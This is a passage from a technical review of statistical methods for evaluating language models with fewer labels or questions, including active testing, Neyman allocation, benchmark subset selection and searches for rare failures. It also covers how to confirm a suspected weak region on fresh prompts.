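The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Here m is the position of the draw, and q_m is the probability the rule assigned to the prompt drawn at that point. If all the remaining prompts are equally likely to be drawn at each draw, every weight is 1.

The table applies the formula, with two labels, to a pool of four prompts. The model fails one of them, so the true failure rate is 25%.

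| Chance of drawing the failed prompt | Average unweighted estimate | Average LURE estimate | Standard deviation of LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as each other prompt | 25% | 25% | 25 points |
| Three times as high | 40% | 25% | 13 points |
| A third as high | 11% | 25% | 46 points |

The LURE estimate is correct on average in every row, but its precision depends on whether the rule favours the right prompts. In the last row, the estimate is usually 0% and occasionally 100% or 117%.

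The ideal score for a prompt is the loss the developer should expect on it. If the scores matched the losses perfectly, a single label would give the exact failure rate. Since nobody knows the losses in advance, a second model, the surrogate, has to estimate them. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. Label a few random prompts and show them to the surrogate as examples.
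2. Have the surrogate predict the probability of each possible label for every prompt in the pool.
3. Use those probabilities to calculate the expected loss of the model under test, the target. This is the prompt's score.
4. Draw a prompt with probability proportional to its score, label it, and record its loss and weight.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out, then average the weighted losses.

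Earlier versions retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes too much compute with a large language model. Berrada and colleagues leave it fixed, so it processes the pool only once. They tested the method on four text classification tasks, including film review sentiment and hate speech detection, with budgets of up to 400 labels. The median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 47% more labels to match it.

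The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B both worked well as surrogates for testing Llama 2 70B. In one experiment, Berrada and colleagues also scored prompts by the surrogate's own uncertainty, so the target had to answer only the prompts chosen for the test, and this still worked well. Estimating the score from the surrogate's predicted labels was less successful, because the surrogate's mistakes then directly affect the estimate. With LURE, a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but not biased.

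Active testing failed on the film reviews when the 70B model was both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. The target had a very high loss on 45 reviews, and 75% of those were mislabelled. A capable surrogate is probably confident about such reviews and gives them little chance of selection, so when the rule does draw one, its large loss gets a large weight. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem, but only 67% of those were mislabelled, so the filter also removed about 45 reviews that the target may really have got wrong. In a real evaluation, getting a second label for high-loss prompts would be safer than deleting them, especially for preference labels, on which annotators often disagree.

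A developer normally runs a test only once, so Berrada and colleagues also provide a way to estimate the test's error from a single run. The method resamples the weighted losses many times and measures how much their average varies. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, and it was less reliable with fewer than 100 labels.

### Neyman allocation

LURE may not work as well when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to free-form answers on four benchmarks, and it did no better than random sampling on any of them. One reason is that uncertainty about wording can look like uncertainty about the answer. But LURE also failed when they measured uncertainty over meanings, so they attribute the failure mainly to how LURE weights the results. When a prompt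 is easy for the surrogate but not for the target, LURE gives its result a very large weight, as in the last row of the table above.

Their alternative is to divide the pool into groups, or strata, and draw prompts uniformly within each one. The developer then averages the groups' failure rates, weighted by their shares of the pool. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the most precise way to divide the labels is to make each group's number proportional to

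group size × standard deviation of the loss within the group

For a failure rate f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The table works this out for the example pool and 200 labels.

| Group | Share of pool | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 5% | 0.218 | 0.153 | 122 |
| Writing | 25% | 10% | 0.300 | 0.075 | 60 |
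| Medical | 4% | 30% | 0.458 | 0.018 | 15 |
| Medical, in Swahili | 1% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.005 | 4 |

The labels add up to 201 because of rounding. The standard error of the overall failure rate is the sum of the fifth column divided by √200, or 1.77 points. It would be 1.83 points if the labels followed the pool's proportions exactly, and 1.89 points for a simple random sample. The gain is modest, equivalent to about 26 extra random labels, because the two groups with high failure rates make up only 5% of the pool.

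The rule also requires the developer to guess the failure rates before testing. If the developer wrongly expected the model to fail on only 0.1% of coding prompts, coding would get 37 labels and the standard error would rise to 2.63 points, which is higher than with random sampling.

Liu and colleagues estimate the standard deviations by having a smaller surrogate model answer every prompt ten times and measuring how varied the answers are. Prompts with ten identical answers form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size. Within each stratum, p is the average share of answers that match the most common one, and they use √(p(1 − p)) as the estimate of the standard deviation. They add 0.75 to this estimate so that no stratum gets too few labels. Because √(p(1 − p)) can't exceed 0.5, a prompt in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be drawn as one in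 the most certain. In the example with the wrong guess about coding, adding 0.75 to each group's standard deviation would bring the standard error back to 1.78 points.

The method reduced the squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average) than random sampling to reach the same precision. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, dividing the pool into strata and sampling them in proportion to size cut the squared error by 9% on average. Using the surrogate to allocate the labels brought the reduction to 16%, close to the 17% that Liu and colleagues obtained with the true standard deviations.

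These benchmarks all have answers that a program can check. The method is untested on open-ended responses such as poems, where noise in the grading could hide the gain. Applying it to the whole example pool would require generating a million surrogate answers, so it makes most sense when labels are expensive and the pool is small.

### The question decides the allocation

A test can give a precise overall score but almost no information about a small group. The table compares several ways to divide 200 labels.

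| Allocation | Coding / writing / medical / Swahili | Standard error, overall | Standard error, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to group size | 140 / 50 / 8 / 2 | 1.83 points | 35 points |
| Neyman | 122 / 60 / 15 / 4 | 1.77 points | 25 points |
| 50 for Swahili, Neyman for the rest | 93 / 46 / 11 / 50 | 2.01 points | 7 points |
| Equal | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 2.42 points | 7 points |

Neyman allocation gives Swahili only four labels because the group makes up 1% of the pool. An error of 25 points in the Swahili rate changes the overall rate by 0.25 points. But four labels are close to useless for a developer who wants to know whether the model is safe to offer to Swahili speakers. Reserving 50 labels for Swahili reduces the error in the Swahili rate to 7 points and raises the overall error by only about a quarter of a point. This seems a good compromise for a developer who cares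 about both rates.

The best allocation also depends on the target distribution. With the earlier harm weights, which count a medical error ten times as much as any other error, Neyman allocation would give the four groups 66, 32, 80 and 22 labels. If the aim is to compare two models, the allocation should use the standard deviation of the difference between their results on the same prompt, so more labels should go to groups where the models often disagree.

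### Running a model on fewer benchmark questions

An existing benchmark already has answers, so evaluation mainly requires computing time to run the model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of tests, took 4,200 GPU hours. Several methods therefore choose a small subset of questions and use it to estimate the full score. Many rely on results from older models, called source models.

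In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) calculate how strongly the source models' confidence in the correct answers is correlated for each pair of questions. They cluster the questions by these correlations, keep the most central one in each cluster as its anchor point, and weight it by the size of the cluster. In one test, they ran a new model on 30 of 872 film reviews and used the results to predict its answers on the rest with 92% accuracy. They warn that this works only if the correlations found in the source models also hold for the new model. Correlations found in older BERT models, for example, carried over poorly to other model families.

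Item response models come from educational testing. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The source models' results give the difficulties, and the new model's answers on the subset give its ability. The formula then predicts the new model's answers to the remaining questions. The tinyBenchmarks project used a richer version to reduce benchmarks to about 100 questions each.

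Estimating difficulties requires results from many models. Yao and colleagues had only 18, and the similarities between questions changed considerably depending on which models they used. Their method instead uses embeddings of the questions and reference answers, and chooses a subset by facility location within each benchmark. With 200 questions, the error in the overall score was 5.3%, compared with 7.9% for random selection. The average error within five categories, such as coding and mathematics, was 11.3%, compared with 17.4%. The overall error is smaller because an overestimate in one category can cancel an underestimate in another.

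Yao and colleagues still needed scores from 12 models to tune one setting. They also didn't compare their method with a random draw stratified by benchmark, which would have been a stronger baseline. With 80 questions, K-center selection on the same embeddings had larger category errors than random choice.

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions to cover a model's capabilities. The method runs Llama 3.1 8B on every question, records which of its neurons contribute most to each answer, and then repeatedly adds the question that brings in the most neurons not yet covered. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, 100 questions chosen this way ranked 17 models almost exactly as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.992 compared with 0.953 for random questions. However, the estimated scores were off by 4.07 points on average, compared with 2.88 for random questions. Wang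 and colleagues argue that rankings matter more than absolute scores. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but deciding whether a failure rate is low enough for release depends on the absolute score.

Newer methods try to use existing results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) drops the requirement that earlier models answered the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks from scores on others, and uses disagreement between predictors to estimate which predictions are reliable.

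### New models that are better than the old ones

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method used a new model's answers to only 50 questions. In one experiment, the source models and new models came from the same random mix. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the top 30%, which is closer to how developers use benchmarks. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true scores for seven of the methods.

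| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response model combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

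When the tested models were similar to those used to fit it, a regression that predicts the full score from 50 random questions beat most of the methods that choose questions carefully. The choice of questions therefore mattered less there than learning how results on the subset relate to the full score. For stronger models, the regression's error was almost three times that of a plain average, because it was fitted only on weak models and the relationship didn't hold outside their range.

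The only method that still beat random sampling on average was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It uses the source models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then uses those predictions only to correct the random sample:

estimate = sample score + (share of questions not sampled) × (average prediction for the rest − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model gets 80% on 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The predictions average 84% on those 50 questions and 79% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was too easy. The corrected estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (79 − 84), or about 75%. If the predictions are useless, the correction averages roughly zero and the method is about as good as a random sample. AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but its error was only 13% lower on average, and the advantage shrank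 to 2% with 200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models, where the error was 3.3 points and the best methods did better with 50 questions. For a new frontier model, running more random questions is probably the safest choice.

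### Rare bad draws and BestRand

A random subset usually works well but is occasionally far off. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, a paper from November 2026, explain that this happens because models tend to fail on the same questions. If a subset happens to be too easy, it overstates almost every model's score at once. The standard deviation of this shared error is

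s = c·σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across questions, ρ is the average correlation between models' results, M is now the number of models, and c depends on the size of the subset. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the subset has 100, and 50 models each score about 80%. Then s is 0.5 points if the models' results are uncorrelated and 2.1 points if the average correlation is 0.3. In the second case, about 6% of random subsets shift the average score by more than 4 points, and testing 1,000 models instead of 50 would barely reduce s. A shared error affects rankings much less because it moves the models' scores in the same direction.

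Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the most representative one:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the subset, and run five older models, called probes, on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool, and calculate the probes' average scores on each.
4. Choose the subset on which those scores are closest to the pool averages, and run all new models on it.

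For a subset of 100 questions, the probes answer 400 questions each, so the set-up requires as many answers as running two models on the full benchmark of 1,000 questions. Step 3 reuses the probes' answers and needs no further model runs.

Ling and colleagues tested the method on 70 benchmarks: 44 for text, 16 for tasks that include images or other media, and 10 for agents that use tools. They compared it with tinyBenchmarks, anchor points, ZipBench (another clustering method) and SparseEval, which predicts the full score with a linear model or a small neural network. The table shows the average error in points when each method keeps a given share of the questions.

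| Method | Text, 2% | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Multimodal, 10% | Agents, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 12.53 | 11.70 | 11.80 | 14.00 | 12.65 |

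On text, BestRand's average error across all subset sizes was 16% lower than random sampling's, about the same improvement as sampling 40% more questions at random. Its main benefit is that it was about half as likely as random sampling, ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks to produce a large error. It also held up better than the regressions in Zhang and colleagues' study when the new models were stronger than the probes. In that case, its average error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random sampling. BestRand uses the older models only to choose questions, so it doesn't rely on a learned prediction that could fail on a stronger model.

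The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage because they had only five source models to learn from. In the experiment with similar models, Zhang and colleagues gave them more than 60. With hundreds or thousands of source models, the strongest alternatives were about as good as BestRand. BestRand's advantage is clearest for a new benchmark that few models have been tested on.

### Near-duplicates: correcting a benchmark or changing it

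Removing near-duplicate questions saves computing time, but it also changes the weight of each topic. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's questions are similar chemistry questions. Model A answers 90% of these and 60% of the others correctly, while model B answers 70% and 75%. Model A scores higher on the full benchmark, 78% to 72%. If removing near-duplicates reduces chemistry to 20% of the questions, model B scores higher, 74% to 66%.

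Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, regard such a change as a correction. They consider a benchmark biased when some topics have too many similar questions, and they remove the excess using a graph. Each question is a point, and lines connect questions according to the distance between their embeddings. An algorithm then looks for the largest set of questions in which no two are connected. They tested this on four benchmarks with 66 models. Removing 37% to 45% of the questions left the ranking of models almost unchanged, and the average correlation with the full benchmark was 0.992. Removing about 90% lowered the correlation to 0.905. The changes were largest on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

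Kjorvezir and colleagues report that repeated runs of their algorithm produced nearly identical rankings, even when those rankings differed from the original ones. This shows only that the method is repeatable, since always choosing the hardest questions would also produce the same ranking every time. The paper doesn't report results for random subsets of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the change in rankings came from using fewer questions.

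The description of the graph also contradicts the graph's purpose. As described, the graph connects questions whose distance is *above* a threshold, so a set without connections would contain only questions similar to each other. If the experiments followed that rule, they removed unusual questions and kept near-duplicates.

Whether removing duplicates corrects a benchmark depends on the target distribution. If 60% of real requests are about chemistry, the original benchmark has the right balance, and removing duplicates distorts it. If the chemistry questions are there because someone filled in a template hundreds of times, their share isn't evidence of what users need, and reducing it makes sense.

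A developer who wants to save computing time without changing the balance can run one question from each cluster and weight it by the cluster's size, as with anchor points. This assumes that a model gets similar results on all the questions in a cluster, but questions with similar embeddings can differ in difficulty. The developer can check this assumption by running a few models on every question in a sample of clusters.

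Near-duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten near-duplicates, and a model always gets either all ten questions in a group right or all ten wrong. If it scores 80%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the real figure is 4 points because there are only 100 independent results. Calculating the standard error from group averages corrects this without removing any questions.

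## Choosing test prompts to find unknown failures

A test can estimate a model's overall score accurately and still miss a serious failure. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 prompts in a pool ask about combining two particular medicines, and the model always answers them dangerously. A random test of 2,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing none of them, and missing them changes the estimated failure rate by only 0.02 percentage points. A developer who wants to find such failures has to choose test prompts differently from one who wants an accurate average score.

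### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, about 3/p prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Random prompts needed |
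|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A service with a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures a day at the lowest of these rates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release. It treats estimating how often such events happen as a separate problem from exploring what they look like.

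The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the distribution the prompts came from. A random draw of 300 from the example pool contains about three Swahili prompts. If the model fails on none of the three, its failure rate for Swahili could still be as high as 63%.

The bound also assumes that prompts on which the model fails are as likely to appear in the test as in actual use. If a tester writes 300 prompts and none mentions drug combinations, the test can't reveal failures on that topic, however common they are among users. In an adaptive search, each prompt depends on earlier results, so the prompts are neither independent nor typical of use. If a determined search finds no failures, that is reassuring, but no simple formula converts the result into a limit on the failure rate. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 prompts until they pass can't use the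 bound either and needs 300 new prompts.

Reweighting can still recover the overall failure rate if the tester knows each prompt's chance of selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method to estimate very low error rates. It samples more from regions where failures are concentrated, and mixes in ordinary samples to keep the weights from growing too large.

Sampling only one response per prompt can also miss failures, since a prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time passes a single check 99% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies which of the prompts with no observed failures to sample again when the budget can't cover them all.

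### Minimum quotas for known regions

A quota sets a fixed number of test prompts for each region, regardless of its share of use. In the example pool, a developer could test 59 random prompts from each of the four groups, or 236 in total. If the model fails on 5% of the prompts in one group, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in that group.

That 95% applies to each region separately. If a model failed on 5% of prompts in each of 20 regions, there would be a 63% chance of seeing no failures in at least one region. Raising the quota to 117 prompts per region would reduce this to about 5%.

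*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies quotas to tests written by language models. It sets targets for subject, question format and difficulty, counts the shortfalls after each batch, and requests more questions to fill them. However, quotas can't ensure coverage of a kind of question that nobody has specified.

### Capability trees

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, derive the regions from the test questions themselves:

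1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. K-means divides the vectors into two to ten clusters, then divides each cluster again, which produces a tree with single questions at the ends.
4. A language model names each node by summarizing the skills below it.
5. A statistical test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a chosen threshold. The program reports a node only if every child with at least 20 questions is also below it.

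The last condition keeps the report specific. If accuracy is low for medical questions overall but acceptable for those in English, the program moves down the tree and may report only those in Swahili.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry. Zeng and colleagues used their tree to search for weaknesses on 4,000 of the problems, then checked them on 1,000 others. Models scored lower on held-out questions about weaknesses the tree found than on those about weaknesses found by two earlier methods. The tree was also better at recovering ten weaknesses the researchers had planted in simulated results.

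A model can do poorly on a node for reasons other than a lack of ability. On Chatbot Arena, the tree flagged a node about sensitive communication where GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

The tree can contain only skills that existing questions test. It may also merge groups whose differences matter, because the language model describes each skill without the question's details. "Identifying causes of fever" could describe both an English question and a Swahili one, which would put them in the same node.

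### Generating questions that are hard but valid

A language model can write questions on topics that no existing test covers. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposes five topics in a field such as history, and a filter drops those whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 then uses relevant articles to write 50 questions with answers on each remaining topic. The articles let it write questions that it could not reliably answer from memory. The model under test answers without the articles, and GPT-4 uses the accuracy on each topic to propose five more. The process runs for eight rounds.

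The table shows the error rate of the best model tested. In the middle column, GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier results.

| Field | Human-written questions | AutoBencher without feedback | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 25.7% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 14.4% | 47.5% |

Feedback made the questions harder in all three fields. However, the reported error rate for multilingual questions was 11.3%, compared with 60.6% for human-written ones, which conflicts with the paper's statement that difficulty rose in every domain. A run cost about $15 and could reveal specific gaps. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, a system of mass production.

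Human checkers found that about 5% of AutoBencher's answers were wrong. If a strong model fails on 10% of the questions, up to half of its apparent failures could be errors in the answer key. Searching for hard questions makes this worse, because a question with a wrong answer in the key looks hard for every model.

Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they compared six models as question writers. Models that wrote more invalid questions also produced tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions that require several steps, and human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 20% correctly. If it failed on every invalid question, those would account for 30% of its errors.

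AutoBencher's popularity filter keeps the questions relevant to many people but removes the obscure topics where a rare failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

### Following failures without repeating them

A search that learns from earlier failures can find more of them for the same effort. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of AI meeting assistants, reports that this kind of search found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. But the search may find one failure and then return hundreds of versions of it.

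Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, alternate between broad and local search. For broad search, the program clusters the questions tried so far, shows a language model one from each cluster, and asks for a question on a different topic. For local search, the language model varies an existing question, for example by changing a name. The program decides which question to build on by calculating

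failure rate + β·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of follow-ups to that question, the failure rate is the share of them that the tested model got wrong, and N is the number of follow-ups to the question it came from. The square root favours questions that the search has barely explored. With β = 0.5 and N = 22, a question with 12 failures in 20 follow-ups scores 0.80, while one with a single failure in two follow-ups scores 1.12 and goes next.

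Llama 3.1 8B failed on 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, depending on which benchmark supplied the starting questions. It failed on 38% to 67% of the questions from AutoDetect, an earlier method. These figures measure how efficiently each method finds failures, not how often users would see one.

Huang and colleagues then grouped the failures by question and type of error. They found 11 groups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with two from existing benchmarks. Some of the extra groups may come from the method itself, since varying one question creates a tight cluster. Across five models, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no group. The method covers only questions with checkable answers, so it would not find bad advice or a tactless reply.

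Reading the clusters helps show which failures are real. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a study that includes a voice assistant for cars, reviewers read 20 tests per cluster and merged related clusters on an expert's advice. This left six types of failure, and the expert considered all of them realistic. The most common was carrying out only part of a request.

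In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) looked for hard topics instead of individual hard questions. They listed about 3,000 topics and had a program find web texts on them for models to translate. At each step, the program either tries a new topic or returns to the one with the worst translations so far. A cap on samples per topic makes it move on; without the cap, it got stuck. After 4,500 samples, or 6% of a full evaluation, it had found ten topics nearly as hard as the ten hardest. The hardest topic was the difference between prison and jail, which few people would think to include in a translation test.

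Using the difficulty of similar topics to guide the search did not improve it, so topics similar to a hard one may be easy. Ranking topics by average difficulty can also miss a topic where most translations are good but a few are dangerously wrong.

Their experiments show why a search needs a second measure of quality. When an automatic score called MetricX guided the search, difficulty on MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1 between steps 2,000 and 20,000, but difficulty on a second score fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The search had begun to exploit MetricX's mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend averaging two different scores, or stopping when a score that doesn't guide the search no longer improves.

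### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to observe directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk by extrapolation:

1. Draw random test prompts from the distribution expected after release.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
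3. Calculate −ln(−ln p) for each prompt and keep the ten highest values.
4. Fit a straight line to these values against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%, so −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability would be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

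Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a language model had written to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In most of the experiments, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one specific answer or keyword, not of every harmful response.

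Step 2 takes a lot of compute if it requires sampling whole responses. If the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, a set of 500 ordinary samples has only a 5% chance of including one. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) can estimate such a probability from 500 samples. It draws responses from an unsafe model and reweights them to match the model under test.

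The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which is doubtful when people adapt their prompts to get around a model's safeguards. It is also based on only ten values, so an unusual test set can shift it.

A more basic problem is a kind of prompt that the small test never includes. If a share ε of prompts belongs to that kind, the chance that it is absent from m test prompts but present among N prompts after release is

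(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) derives this formula. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the test has 1,000 prompts and the model receives a million prompts after release, there is a 99% probability that the rare kind of prompt is missing from the test but appears after release. The fitted line would then describe only the ordinary prompts, and could be badly wrong about the rare kind.

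### Confirming a weak region on fresh prompts

Each of these procedures compares many regions and selects the worst, which will look bad partly by chance. Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of prompts in each of 100 groups, and a developer tests 20 prompts per group. A group will have two failures on average, but the worst group will have about six on average, a failure rate of 30%. Six failures would be significant in a standard test of that group alone, since a group chosen beforehand has only a 1.1% chance of six or more. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups has six or more is 68%.

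Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where ordinary confidence intervals are misleading for a group of patients that researchers picked because its results were extreme. EvalTree can have the same problem, because Zeng and colleagues test many nodes without correcting for the number of tests.

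To confirm a suspected region, the developer should write down its definition, draw new random prompts that fit it, and test only those. The new prompts should not be variants of the failures that raised the suspicion, since variants would probably fail for the same reason. If the developer tests 100 new prompts and requires at least 20 failures to call the region weak, a region with a true failure rate of 10% has a 0.2% chance of being called weak, while one with a true failure rate of 30% has a 99% chance. A second person should check the failed answers, in case the answer key or the guidelines are wrong.

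When several regions look suspicious, the developer also needs to correct for the number of tests used to confirm them. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does badly, searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on another. It compares each group with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance, then adjusts for the number of groups to limit the expected share of false alarms.

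Holding prompts back leaves fewer for the search. If fresh prompts are scarce, one alternative is to use a statistical model that pulls each group's estimate towards the average. In simulations, *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) found that such models generally worked well if their assumptions fitted the data, whereas reusing the same data without this adjustment worked poorly.

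### Turning confirmed failures into feedback

Once developers confirm a weak region, they can send the prompts the model failed on to annotators for feedback, along with new prompts from the same region. Annotators need at least one good response to prefer, so if the model always fails, developers may have to get one from a stronger model or a specialist.

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on generated examples aimed at weaknesses that EvalTree had found. Its accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of examples aimed at mathematics in general. Huang and colleagues trained models on failures that ProbeLLM had found. Accuracy on similar questions improved until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly, while general benchmark results stayed stable. They suspect that larger sets contained too many examples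 of the same narrow failures. Both experiments trained models on answers, so neither shows how many preference labels it would take to fix a weakness.

To check the repair, the developer should keep some of the region's new prompts out of training. Suppose the developer collects 150 new Swahili medical prompts, sends 100 to annotators and holds back 50. If the failure rate on those 50 fell from 50% to 20%, that would be convincing, but a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be chance. The developer can then use the original random test set to check whether the repair has made the model worse elsewhere.
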